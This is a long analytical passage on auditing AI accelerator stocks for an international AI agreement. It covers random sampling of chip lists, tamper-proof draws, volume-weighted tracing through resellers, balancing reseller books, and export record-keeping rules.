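Returns can put the same chip on the list twice. Suppose the list has a million units, 10,000 of them hidden. Makers repair 200,000 of the others and record each as a new delivery when they ship it back. The list then has 1.2 million rows, and the chance that 299 draws all miss the hidden units rises from 5% to 8%. A repaired chip should keep its original row, with the return added to its history.

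A replacement chip needs its own row, and the chip it replaces must stay on the list. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as faulty, receive replacements, and keep both. Spares also belong on the list, even if no one has ever switched them on. If the auditor samples one, an inspector can check it in the storeroom.

Scrapped units also stay on the list until someone proves they were destroyed. If an owner's word were enough to remove a chip, owners could easily avoid the audit by falsely reporting chips as scrapped.

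### Old chips and makers outside the agreement

Millions of accelerators were already in use before anyone proposed an agreement. If the foundry has kept their identifiers, the auditor can list them even without knowing who owns them now. The auditor may draw a chip that nobody can find, which is at least evidence that something is missing. If only the total is known, the auditor has to rely on owners to come forward. Suppose makers sold 5 million accelerators before the records began, owners present 4.6 million, and there is proof that another 200,000 were destroyed. The remaining 200,000 are unaccounted for, so the auditor adds them to the gap.

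That part of the gap shrinks as a percentage while the industry grows. If the stock of chips multiplied by 2.5 every year, a gap of 5% today would be 2% in a year and 0.8% in two. The number of chips in the gap would stay the same until they wore out, which Epoch AI expects to take between three and six years. If an agreement froze production, the percentage would not fall either.

The published proposals concentrate on getting existing chips under observation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of verification methods, describes two ways to make the first count. Owners could declare their chips and inspectors visit to check, or inspectors could monitor the fabrication plants. Security cameras or devices on the chips would then show whether the counted chips stayed where they were. Monitoring the plants misses chips that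 left before it began. Declarations can cover those, but a cheating owner would leave out the chips it was hiding. The two methods work best together, because inspectors can check declarations against the plants' output.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Members would locate existing accelerators, consolidate them and track new ones from production, and the agreement would allow only very small clusters outside monitored sites. To find existing chips, police and intelligence agencies would use supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Supply-chain records and mandatory reports could supply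 rows for the sampling list. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are more likely to find chips missing from the list, which sampling can't do. Consolidation would also make each trace take much less work, because most would end at one of a few large sites.

Makers outside the agreement are a harder problem, because nobody is obliged to give the auditor a list of what they produce. The auditor could add their whole estimated output to the gap, but the estimates for China are very wide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That total covers more than domestic production, since it includes imports and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Domestic production is also hard to estimate, and Epoch AI has to take its figures for Huawei, one of China's main chip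 designers, from outside analysts. Even an error of 500,000 H100-equivalents in such an estimate would exceed the 1% sampling bound on a world stock of 20 million, which is 200,000.

The alternative is to claim only that at most 1% of the accelerators from participating makers are hidden. This would be accurate, but of limited use if a government outside the agreement could fill a secret data centre with chips from its own plants. An agreement between the United States and China that covers both countries' chip plants avoids most of this problem. As the stockpiling of 2024 suggests, memory sales can give some warning about other countries until they can make enough memory of their own.

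### Units or computing power

Factories make packages, so an auditor looking for a gap has to count units, but an agreement's rules are more likely to concern computing power. The list should therefore record both, with each row giving the accelerator's model and its rating in H100-equivalents.

The choice matters when the chips differ, as they usually do. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, totaling 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in three months, while their total computing power had doubled. A gap of 10,000 units could mean 10,000 H100-equivalents or 25,000, depending on the model. If nobody knows which model is missing, the auditor should assume it is the fastest one the plant was making.

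Rating chips by computing power can understate how well they run AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the H100-equivalent by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform, with the H100 at 1,979 trillion a second. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to satisfy export rules, rates poorly on that measure, yet IFP reports that it is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. To account for memory and the links between chips, Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference in November 2026 and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. An agreement that limits training could reasonably use the 8-bit measure, but one that also limits how many AI systems a country can run would need a second rating in every row.

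### Counting from outside

An outsider without access to the makers' records can still estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and a few months later the group's figure was about 20 million. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to divide its reported quarterly revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price.

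The method can be checked against Nvidia's own statements. The company said it had shipped 4 million Hopper accelerators (H100s and H200s) outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. For Blackwell, the company's figure is 3 million and the model's is 2.54 million. These estimates are good for an outsider, but a 15% error in one product line could hide several hundred thousand chips.

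Estimates for other designers have changed more. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium2, an Amazon accelerator, from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million. It had been inferring the number from one large Amazon project and switched to figures Amazon disclosed.

In April, Epoch AI found a mistake in its data on which companies hold the world's chips. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so it had counted some of them twice. The correction removed around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the estimated world total. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added an estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China.

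The double count made the stock look too large, which in an audit would create a false gap and might lead to a false accusation. An undercount would be more dangerous because it could hide a real gap. An error of 1 million H100-equivalents in either direction is a hundred times the 10,000 that a serious violation might need.

Concentrated ownership could, however, reduce the work the list would take. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an auditor could check most of the list against five companies' inventories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, most of them in TPUs. The remaining 29% of the world's computing power, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to everyone else, including the buyers at the end of the longest resale chains.

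## Drawing units at random and weighting recipients by volume

A complete list doesn't help if someone can influence which rows the auditor picks. Suppose a maker learns in advance that the auditor will take every row whose number ends in 337. It can put its hidden chips on other rows, where no trace will find them. To prevent this, the auditor has to freeze the list first, then generate a random number that no party controls, use it to select the units, and only then contact the firms.

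### Freezing the list

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents a protocol for a company that wants outsiders to check a sample of data it can't publish, such as a secret set of test questions for AI models. The company computes a short code, called a hash, from each item and registers these hashes with several independent servers. As with the code proposed for TSMC's archive, an item changed later would no longer match its hash. A public source of random numbers then generates a value that did not exist when the company registered, which determines the items the company must reveal.

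The same steps would work for a list of chips. The firm or agency that keeps the list would register a code for every row, and the auditor would announce beforehand which future random value will decide the draw. This would take very little computing, since Karamuk and colleagues' software prepares 100,000 items in a fifth of a second.

A party could still cheat by secretly registering many versions of the list and submitting the one whose sample happens to miss the hidden chips. This works because the selection depends on the registered codes, so shuffling the rows produces a different sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the odds for a party with 10 bad items among 1,000 when the auditor samples 100. The party has a 35% chance of escaping one honest draw, but an 88% chance if it can try five times and keep the best result.

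Their remedy is to agree on a name for the audit in advance, such as "deliveries to 30 June", and have every server refuse a second list under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks each server which list it holds. Without these rules, a party that disliked its sample could blame a faulty server and start again under another name. Under them, a real server fault also fails the audit. A chip audit can reduce that risk by using a random value that will be published a week later, which leaves plenty of time to register the list.

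### A number nobody controls

Election officials already produce random numbers in public. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a paper on checking election results against a random sample of ballots, describes how Colorado rolls 20 ten-sided dice at a public ceremony. A standard computer function turns the resulting 20-digit number, called the seed, into as many picks as the audit needs. Nobody can predict the picks before the dice are rolled, and anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards, as *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains. To select 3,000 chips, a program could use the seed to compute a number for every row and take the rows with the 3,000 lowest numbers, so no chip is picked twice.

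Two rival governments might not trust each other to pick random numbers, but they could use a beacon, a service that publishes them at regular intervals. The American standards agency NIST runs one. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that the owner of such a beacon, or anyone who breaks into its machine, can predict or influence the numbers, so China would have good reason to refuse it. Karamuk and colleagues instead use a beacon that a network of organisations runs jointly. It emits a value every three seconds, and no member can learn the value early unless enough of the others collude.

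The governments could also generate the random number themselves. In *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020), each participant picks a secret number and publishes a signed hash of it, which commits them to the number without revealing it. Suppose the list has 1 million rows, the United States picks 618,204 and China picks 730,511. The sum is 1,348,715, and subtracting 1 million gives row 348,715. If either government chose its number at random, the result is random too. But the government that reveals second can work out the result before revealing its number, and may refuse to reveal it if it dislikes the row. The agreement should treat a refusal as a failed audit.

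### Telling the firms last

If the random number is public, a firm that knows its own row numbers can immediately work out which of its chips were drawn. The data holder in Karamuk and colleagues' protocol also learns at once which of its data was drawn, but it can't do much because the hashes have already fixed the data. Cheating is easier with chips because a firm that learns the auditor has drawn a missing chip can use the days before the inspection to prepare a replica or forge a sale.

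One solution is for the auditor to commit to a secret number before the public value appears, then compute the seed from both. The auditor can't steer the draw because it commits before the public value is known. The firms can't work out the draw until the auditor reveals the secret after the last inspection, which lets everyone check the selection. If the audit runs in batches, each batch needs its own secret.

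The auditor also has to avoid revealing which chips were drawn while tracing them. A reseller asked about one serial number may warn the customer who has the chip. If the auditor collects sales records before the draw, it can follow much of the chain of sales without asking anyone. The final holder needs some notice of the inspection, but not much. Avellar and Grunewald suggest 24 to 48 hours for a scheme in which owners send selected chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate.

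### Random checks and targeted checks

The officials who check American exports abroad mostly choose cases that look suspicious. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how they selected shipments that might have been diverted to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. One specialist searched transactions 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. The specialists kept no records of how they chose.

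Of the 676 checks, 38 (5.6%) ended in an unfavourable rating. That figure can't be used to estimate the share of all shipments that were diverted, because the specialists were looking for bad shipments, which should raise the rate, but may also have overlooked the worst ones. The Inspector General recommended more consistent targeting, which makes sense for catching smugglers, but officials would have to select shipments at random to estimate an upper limit on the amount of smuggling.

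The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that the bureau makes about 1,500 such checks a year, compared with millions of controlled items exported. If the bureau drew 1,500 items at random from a complete list and found them all where they should be, it could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 0.2% were missing, so the number of checks is not the main obstacle. But the institute believes very few of the bureau's routine checks involve AI chips.

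An auditor can use both random and targeted checks but must count them separately. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* applies the same rule to ballots, excluding those that officials choose for a specific reason from the statistical audit unless the random draw also selects them. A warehouse of smuggled chips found through a tip is still proof of a violation, but finding an honest data centre that way does not tighten the bound.

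### Why large buyers get more traces

When an auditor draws individual chips at random, each firm's chance of being selected is proportional to the number of chips it received. A cloud company that received 4% of all chips accounts for about 4% of the traces.

Drawing firms rather than chips may seem simpler, since the auditor will have to deal with firms anyway. Suppose 300,000 chips went through resellers. Twenty large buyers received 12,000 each, and 1,000 small buyers received 60 each. One of the large buyers has diverted all its chips, or 4% of the total.

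If the auditor picks 100 of the 1,020 buyers at random and checks one chip from each, about 98 of the checks will be at small buyers, which hold only a fifth of the chips. There is a 90% chance that the diverter won't be among the 100. If the auditor picks 100 chips at random instead, the chance of missing the diverter falls to 1.7%. Giving every firm an equal chance of being picked is better only when the question is about firms, such as what share of resellers keep poor records.

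Volume weighting makes a firm's chance of selection proportional to the number of units it received. Financial auditors do something similar in monetary-unit sampling. They draw individual dollars from an account and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $50,000 invoice is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as a $50 one. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) notes that this method is common in financial auditing and that election audits would come much closer to it if the law let auditors select precincts by the size of the error each could contain. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) explains that the weighted draw needs a smaller sample for the same chance of finding a corrupt count.

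The election paper also raises the legal concern that some voters might object if precincts, and therefore the ballots in them, have different chances of selection. For chips, volume weighting gives every unit the same chance, so large firms face more inspections than small ones, but not more per chip.

If recipients are weighted by the purchases they record, a firm that under-reports is less likely to be selected. A reseller that received 40,000 chips but recorded 4,000 would get a tenth of the traces it should. The auditor should therefore take the weights from the sellers' delivery records and compare them with what the buyers say they received.

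### When a reseller doesn't record serial numbers

Some resellers may know how many chips each customer bought but not which ones. An auditor who draws a particular chip can follow it to such a reseller but no further. The auditor can still make a fair draw by choosing the next buyer at random at each step, with probability proportional to the number of chips that buyer bought from the reseller.

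Suppose distributors bought 300,000 units for resale, and one of them bought 100,000. That distributor sold 40,000 to a reseller, and the reseller sold 10,000 of those to a cloud company. The auditor picks this distributor with probability 1/3, then the reseller with probability 0.4, then the cloud company with probability 0.25. The chance of reaching the cloud company by this route is

1/3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1/30 = 10,000/300,000

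This equals the company's share of the resold units. If the auditor then picks one of the company's 10,000 chips at random, each chip's overall chance of being selected is 1 in 300,000, the same as in a direct draw from all the resold units.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If N units enter the resale trade and the firms along a route receive a, b and c of them in turn, the chance of selecting any one chip at the end is

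a/N × b/a × c/b × 1/c = 1/N

Each firm's total appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so everything cancels except N. A longer route adds more terms that cancel. If the cloud company also bought 5,000 chips through another distributor, the chances for the two routes sum to 15,000/300,000, which is again the company's share.

The proof works only if every unit a firm received is assigned to a recipient. Suppose a reseller received 40,000 chips, but its ledger shows sales of 36,000 and it has none in stock. If the auditor divides by the 36,000 recorded sales, the missing 4,000 can never be drawn. The auditor should instead divide by 40,000 and treat the missing chips as if they had gone to an extra buyer. Each trace that reaches this reseller then has a one-in-ten chance of selecting them. If a reseller does have chips in stock, the auditor should count the stock as another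 buyer, and can check it by visiting the storeroom.

Each step also has to follow the same order as the main draw, with the reseller handing over its ledger before the auditor uses the next random number. At the end of the route, the cloud company must submit 10,000 serial numbers before the auditor picks one. If the company could choose which chip to show, it would always choose one it still had. The auditor should also check the serial numbers against other firms' lists, in case two firms are using the same chips to make up for missing ones.

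This method is weaker than following a known serial number, because an inspector looking for a particular chip knows in advance what to expect. With volume weighting alone, the auditor learns only that the company could produce a listed chip for a randomly chosen place in its purchases. The weights also depend on sales ledgers that a dishonest reseller may have falsified. The auditor should use volume weighting only where the serial-number records end.

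### The least-sampled group

So far every unit has had the same chance of selection, which may waste effort. Suppose makers have delivered 1 million accelerators, 700,000 of them directly to ten large operators and the other 300,000 through resellers. This split is realistic because a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

If the auditor spreads 3,000 traces evenly over the million chips, about 2,100 will go to the large operators and 900 to the resold chips. If all 3,000 traces are clean, the upper limit on hidden chips at 95% confidence is 0.1% of the million, or about 1,000.

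The auditor might instead count every chip at the ten large operators and use all 3,000 traces on the resold ones. Each resold chip is then more than three times as likely to be drawn, and the limit is 0.1% of 300,000, or about 300 hidden chips. Similarly, according to ciferi's *What is stratification in audit sampling?*, financial auditors commonly test every item above a certain value and sample the rest.

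Counting 700,000 chips is much more work than tracing 3,000, and the count has to be very accurate. If it could miss one chip in a thousand, up to 700 could be missing from the large operators. Adding the 300 from the resold part brings the limit back to 1,000, so the full count would not have lowered it.

Sampling the large operators lightly takes less work than counting everything, but it can make the result worse, as the table shows for 3,000 clean traces.

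| Traces at the large operators | Traces of resold chips | Lowest sampling rate | Limit on hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 300 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 2,100 | 900 | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.14% | 2,100 |
| Every chip counted | 3,000 | 1.00% | 300 |

In each case, the limit on hidden chips is about 3 divided by the lowest sampling rate that any chip faces. The reason is easiest to see when each item is selected independently, which Karamuk and colleagues offer as an alternative to drawing a fixed number of items. If the sampling rate is r, a hidden chip escapes selection with probability 1 − r, and K hidden chips all escape with probability (1 − r)^K. This probability falls to 5%, the usual threshold, when K is about 3/r. At a sampling rate of 0.3%, for example, that is about 1,000 hidden chips.

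If the groups have different sampling rates, the cheat's overall chance of escape is the product of its chances in each group where it hides chips. Moving a hidden chip from a heavily sampled group to a lightly sampled one always raises that chance, so a cheat that knows the rates will put all its hidden chips in the group with the lowest rate. CNAS's suggestion of fewer visits might lead inspectors to visit trusted cloud companies at a tenth of the usual rate, which would make the limit ten times as large.

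Exempt chips are never sampled, so the auditor must assume that all of them could be hidden. Shavit would exempt AI chips bought by individuals as long as they remain a small fraction of the total. If 5,000 of the million chips were exempt, the limit on hidden chips in the full-count design would rise from about 300 to about 5,300. The exemption might still be worth having if a violation takes 10,000 chips.

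A bound that both sides can accept has to allow for cheating in any group. A smuggler may have less freedom than the rule assumes, since someone who buys through small resellers probably can't hide chips in a large cloud company's data centres. An auditor who believes this could trace more resold chips and catch more smugglers. But the other government may not share the belief, and the alleged diversion at Super Micro began inside a large server builder.

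The auditor can still concentrate on suspicious groups, though this modestly raises the overall limit on hidden chips. Suppose it spreads 2,000 traces evenly and uses the other 1,000 on 50,000 chips that went through high-risk resellers. The lowest tracing rate drops from 0.3% to 0.2%, so the overall limit rises from 1,000 chips to 1,500. But if 500 chips are hidden among the 50,000, the auditor is almost certain to find at least one. With all 3,000 traces spread evenly, the chance would be 78%.

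Dividing the chips into groups can also make an even draw more predictable for governments. If a country has 20,000 of the million chips, a plain draw of 3,000 will select about 60 of them, but it could easily select 45 or 75. The auditor can instead draw exactly 60 chips at random from that country. Every chip keeps the same 0.3% chance of selection, so the overall limit stays at about 1,000, and the government knows how many inspections to expect.

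### Drawing whole shipments

Chips travel in batches that usually share one set of papers, so drawing whole shipments and checking every chip in them would save work. But if chips go missing as a group, this kind of sample can miss all of them, just as it can when an inspector picks buildings instead of chips.

Suppose the million chips left their makers in 10,000 shipments of 100. The auditor draws 300 shipments and inspects all 30,000 chips in them. If a cheat has hidden 1,000 chips, the chance that the auditor finds nothing depends on how many shipments the cheat took them from.

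| How the cheat took 1,000 chips | Chance that 300 drawn shipments miss them all |
|---|---|
| All 100 from each of 10 shipments | 74% |
| 50 from each of 20 shipments | 54% |
| 10 from each of 100 shipments | 5% |
| 1 from each of 1,000 shipments | practically none |

A cheat who knows this will divert whole shipments. The auditor can then conclude only that at most about 100 shipments, or 1% of the total, were diverted, which is 10,000 chips. Tracing 300 single chips would have given the same limit with a hundredth of the inspections. If the auditor had drawn the 30,000 inspected chips individually, the limit would have been about 100 chips.

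Dividing 3 by the lowest sampling rate still works, but it now gives an upper limit on diverted shipments rather than chips. If each shipment has a 3% chance of selection, the limit is 3/0.03, or 100 shipments. The larger the shipments, the more hidden chips that limit allows. If a cheat diverts a single shipment of 1,000 chips, an auditor who draws 3% of all shipments has a 97% chance of missing it.

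If shipments differ in size, drawing them with equal chances also repeats the mistake made with firms. A crate with one eight-chip server would be as likely to be drawn as a delivery of 5,000 chips. The auditor can correct this by weighting shipments by the number of chips in them, but has to assume that all the chips in a diverted shipment are missing.

Drawing single chips and tracing them through the shared paperwork is usually better. Checking the papers for one chip takes about as much work as checking them for its whole shipment, and the inspector has only one chip to find. The inspector can also look at the chips around it, which may reveal a partial theft, but the auditor should count the visit as one draw.

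Drawing chips individually still gives some of the travel savings of drawing in batches. Shavit notes that sending an inspector to a site may be cost-effective when the site holds several of the selected chips. In the even draw of 3,000, each of the ten large operators would have about 210 selected chips. The 900 resold chips would be scattered over many more owners, so inspecting them would take most of the travel.

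## Following a unit through resale records

After the draw, the auditor has a chip's identifier and the name of its first recipient, and needs to find the building where an inspector can look for the chip.

Suppose the chip's first recipient was a server builder in California, which fitted it into a server with seven other chips. The builder sold 50 of these servers to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sold 12 to a reseller in Malaysia, and the reseller sold four to a data-centre operator near Kuala Lumpur. The builder's assembly records show which server contains the chip, so from then on the auditor follows that server's serial number.

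### The documents behind a sale

Each sale in the chain leaves a similar set of papers.

| Document | Who normally holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer and seller | What the buyer asked for, and the delivery address |
| Invoice and packing list | Buyer, seller and customs | What the seller charged for and packed, often with serial numbers |
| Export filing | Exporter, its freight forwarder and the American government | The goods, value, recipient and destination that the exporter declared |
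| Air waybill, or bill of lading for sea freight | Shipper, carrier and recipient | That a carrier accepted a number of packages for a destination |
| Warehouse receipt | Warehouse and its client | That packages arrived on a given date |
| Transfer of title | Buyer and seller | Who owned the servers, and from when |
| Intake record | Operator of the final site | The serial number and rack position that the operator entered on arrival |

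The purchase order is the weakest evidence, because the buyer can still cancel and the seller usually hasn't chosen which machines to send. The invoice or packing list is more useful if it lists serial numbers. If the distributor's invoice to the Malaysian reseller only lists "12 servers", the auditor can't tell whether the server being traced was among them. The warehouse may have scanned the serial numbers when it shipped the servers. If it didn't, the auditor has to choose the next buyer at random, weighted by volume.

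The export filing covers only the shipment out of the United States. The exporter or its freight forwarder submits it before the goods leave, and the government's system returns a transaction number as proof. The later sale from Singapore to Malaysia would appear in those countries' customs records. A server built in Taiwan and shipped straight to Singapore would have no American filing.

Transport papers are good evidence because the carrier usually has no stake in the sale, but carriers count boxes and rarely open them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites news reports of smugglers who relabelled chip shipments as tea or toys. The recorded weight can expose a false label. If each server weighs 130 kilograms, a waybill for 12 of them should show more than 1,500 kilograms.

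Many export sales also include a statement in which the buyer promises not to use the goods for a forbidden purpose or pass them to a forbidden customer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on auditing companies' export compliance, points out that a buyer who intends to divert the goods won't admit it on the form. The auditor should therefore seek evidence for the statement from someone other than the buyer.

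The best check is to compare the seller's and buyer's records of the same sale. If the distributor recorded sending 12 servers on 3 March and the reseller recorded receiving 10 on 9 March, at least one record is wrong. Economists similarly compare national trade statistics, since the exporting and importing countries both report the same trade. The two values should differ only by the cost of transport and insurance. *Misreporting Trade*, which studied these paired reports, found that the gaps also vary with tariffs, taxes and corruption, which suggests that firms misreport on purpose. A chip auditor can compare units instead of values, so that transport costs don't affect the comparison.

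### The proposal to check export documents

Avellar and Grunewald developed the most detailed document check for AI chips. They would trace a random sample of exported chips through their paperwork, from the manufacturer to the final facility.

A reviewer first checks that the export was legal by comparing the licence, or the documents for whatever exception the exporter relied on, with the export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement. The parties, quantities and destinations should all match. The reviewer then checks that the goods moved as declared by comparing the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving reports and stock logs.

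The exporter's compliance staff, an accredited outside auditor or the Bureau of Industry and Security could do both steps. The bureau already has the authority, though Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it uses that authority. Outside auditors would need an accreditation system, which does not exist yet, and the bureau would have to give them access to export filings, which are not public. Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to do much of the reading.

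Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "Low", the grade they give to checks that a moderately resourced cheat could defeat without help. The rating is their judgement rather than a test result, and it reflects the risk of forged papers and hidden ownership. They also limit the check to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because resales are hard to follow and it is hard to hold anyone liable for them.

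That limit makes sense for enforcing export law, where catching some illegal sales is useful, but it would make a bound on hidden chips too loose to be useful. If resellers handled 300,000 of a million delivered units, as in the earlier example, an auditor who traced only direct sales would have to assume that all 300,000 could be hidden.

The low rating matters less when a trace ends in an inspection, because the inspector needs the papers only to find out where the server is supposed to be. Someone who forges an invoice to show that a server went to Kuala Lumpur still has to produce one there with the right serial number.

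### Balancing a reseller's books

Following one server tests only the entries about that server. While the auditor has the reseller's books open, it can also test whether they account for every unit the reseller received:

opening stock + units received = units sold + units returned to suppliers + units scrapped + closing stock

Units that customers return count as received. Suppose a reseller sold 400 accelerators to a smuggler and left the sale out of its ledger.

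| Entry | Units |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 200 |
| Received during the year | 5,000 |
| Recorded sales | −4,300 |
| Returned to suppliers | −150 |
| Scrapped, with proof of destruction | −50 |
| Stock that should be in the storeroom | 700 |
| Stock the auditor counts | 300 |
| Missing | 400 |

The omitted sale shows up as 400 missing units. Theft or clerical error could have caused the shortfall instead of smuggling, but the reseller now has to explain it. The auditor should take the 5,000 figure from the suppliers' delivery records, because the reseller could otherwise hide the shortfall by recording only 4,600 units received. The auditor should also check each chip model separately, because a reseller could keep the total correct by replacing 400 missing H100s with 400 old, cheap accelerators.

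Balancing resellers' books can catch cheating that random draws would miss. Suppose a reseller received 5,000 of the million units on the list, and 400 of those are missing. If the auditor draws 3,000 units from the list, there is about a 30% chance that none of the missing ones comes up. But the auditor will draw about 15 of the 5,000 units that the reseller received, so if it balances the books of every reseller that a trace passes through, it will almost certainly reach this one and find the gap.

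Two firms working together can defeat the check. Suppose the reseller records the 400 units as a sale to a friendly data-centre company, and the company records them as bought and installed. The reseller's recorded sales rise to 4,700, so its storeroom should hold 300 units, which it does. The company's books also balance. The smuggler can even supply the money for a real bank transfer between the two firms. An auditor who compares the ledgers and counts the units in the reseller's storeroom will find nothing wrong.

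The false entries have shifted the shortfall to the data-centre company, which now claims 400 more accelerators than it has. An inspector who counts its racks will discover this. The company could avoid being caught by recording a further sale to a firm that has closed, or to one in a country that refuses inspectors. But the 400 units would still be in the accounts, because the makers' delivery records fix the total at the start of the chain. Auditors should therefore count units recorded as sold to such firms as missing until someone finds the chips.

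### Who has to open their books

The auditor can do none of this without the records, and most of the resellers are private companies in other countries.

American law requires firms to keep records that an investigator can use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762—Recordkeeping* (2021) covers the contracts, correspondence, account books and financial records connected with controlled exports, including known re-exports. It applies to people abroad as well as in the United States. The Bureau's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* requires firms to keep the records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export and any known re-export or transfer within a country.

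But the rules were not written to trace individual chips. They cover records that a firm makes or obtains, so a reseller that never records serial numbers has none to keep. The 2021 text expressly requires serial numbers only for certain firearms. A firm that stores its records as digital images must be able to find a transaction by party, country or document number, but need not be able to find it by the serial number of the goods. The text also exempts most warranty certificates, which could have helped an auditor trace a chip.

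The five-year retention period may also be too short. Accelerators can last about six years, and each firm's period restarts only for later transfers that it knows about, so a distributor could lawfully destroy the invoice for a chip that is still running. But once a US government agency has requested a record, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. Auditors should therefore request the records as early as possible, and an agreement should require firms to keep them for as long as the chip exists.

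Making a foreign firm hand over its records is harder. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. The bureau's *§ 762.7 Producing and inspecting records* also obliges people abroad to produce their records on request, but mentions subpoenas only for people in the United States. A foreign reseller that refused would break the rules. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the bureau can impose civil penalties on foreign firms by itself, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and extradition. A fine would do little to deter a shell company with no American assets.

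Sources disagree about how much the original seller must do. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, says in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that the rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. That is a heavier duty than the "knowledge" standard Avellar and Grunewald describe. Both sources see a gap in enforcement, and C4ADS calls for stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries. A Commerce Department audit also found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up, according to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026).

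A government could close part of the gap by attaching conditions to export licences. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes that importers of certain goods hire an accredited auditor, either as a condition of the licence or in exchange for a licence exemption. To make resales traceable, the conditions could also require the buyer to record every serial number, open its books to the auditor and resell only to firms that accept the same terms. The American programme for approved foreign data centres already requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

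Chip makers could put similar terms in their sales contracts. CNAS recommends that chip makers and their distributors strengthen their checks on customers and require the same of any distributor they sell to. Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025) also argues that companies can do more to find out whether their business partners are evading export controls. But a contract generally binds only the firms that sign it. If the Singapore distributor leaves the audit clause out of its contract with the Malaysian reseller, the server builder may have no right to see the reseller's books. The server builder's main remedy is to stop supplying the distributor. That threat is serious for a firm that hopes to sell servers for years, but much less so for one that can earn enough from a single deal to close afterward. CNAS mentions a smuggler who reportedly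 handled one order worth $120 million.

CNAS also suggests that the bureau use its existing powers to require a notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would help an auditor more than a right to inspect the reseller's books later, because the reseller could not rewrite a notice the government already held when the auditor selected the chip. A dishonest reseller could still send a false notice or none, but the buyer's notice would then have to match to avoid exposing the deception.

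An agreement between governments could go further, because each government has power over the firms on its own territory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip when it is made and recording who controls it from then on, much as drug companies track medicines. Customs officers would check shipments against the register and seize undeclared chips. In Belfield's version, the latest recorded holder is responsible for the chip. Resellers now benefit from not knowing where a chip went, but this rule would give them a good reason to keep receipts, because a reseller that couldn't show where a chip went would have to answer for it.

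The United States would have to change at least one of its rules to join. Census Bureau regulations forbid the American exporter and its agent from disclosing an export filing to a foreign person or government, so the server builder could not give its copy to an inspectorate with Chinese or Malaysian staff.

### Closed firms, secret customers and moving chips

A reseller may have closed by the time the auditor calls. Its supplier's records will show what the reseller bought, and its bank, its carriers or whoever wound up the company may have evidence of what it sold. The auditor can also search the inventories of known data centres for the server's serial number. If the server turns up and passes inspection, the auditor knows where it is, even if nobody can reconstruct how it got there. Otherwise, the trace is unfinished. Dropping unfinished traces would encourage smugglers to sell through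 companies that close soon afterwards.

Firms that are still trading may refuse to name their customers because they have good reason to worry that Nvidia or a rival distributor will approach those customers directly. A reseller could show the names to an independent auditor who is forbidden to pass them on. It could also replace each name with a code, so that the auditor can check that the quantities balance without seeing the buyers, and then reveal the customers only for the units drawn. The reseller would register a hash of each sale before the draw, as the keeper of the sampling list does for each row, so that it could not change a name afterwards.

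Some customers, such as intelligence agencies, may refuse to let even the auditor know where their chips are. The auditor then has to add all of those chips to the upper estimate of hidden chips, as it does with exempt chips.

When chips are leased, one firm owns them and another holds them. A bank in London may own servers that an operator runs in Norway, so an auditor who relied on ownership records would look in London. The auditor should trace who holds the chips and use the lease only to identify that firm. Both firms' inventories also need to show which of them holds the chips, or both could count the same servers in place of missing ones. A register that recorded only exports and changes of ownership would miss a lease between two firms in the same country.

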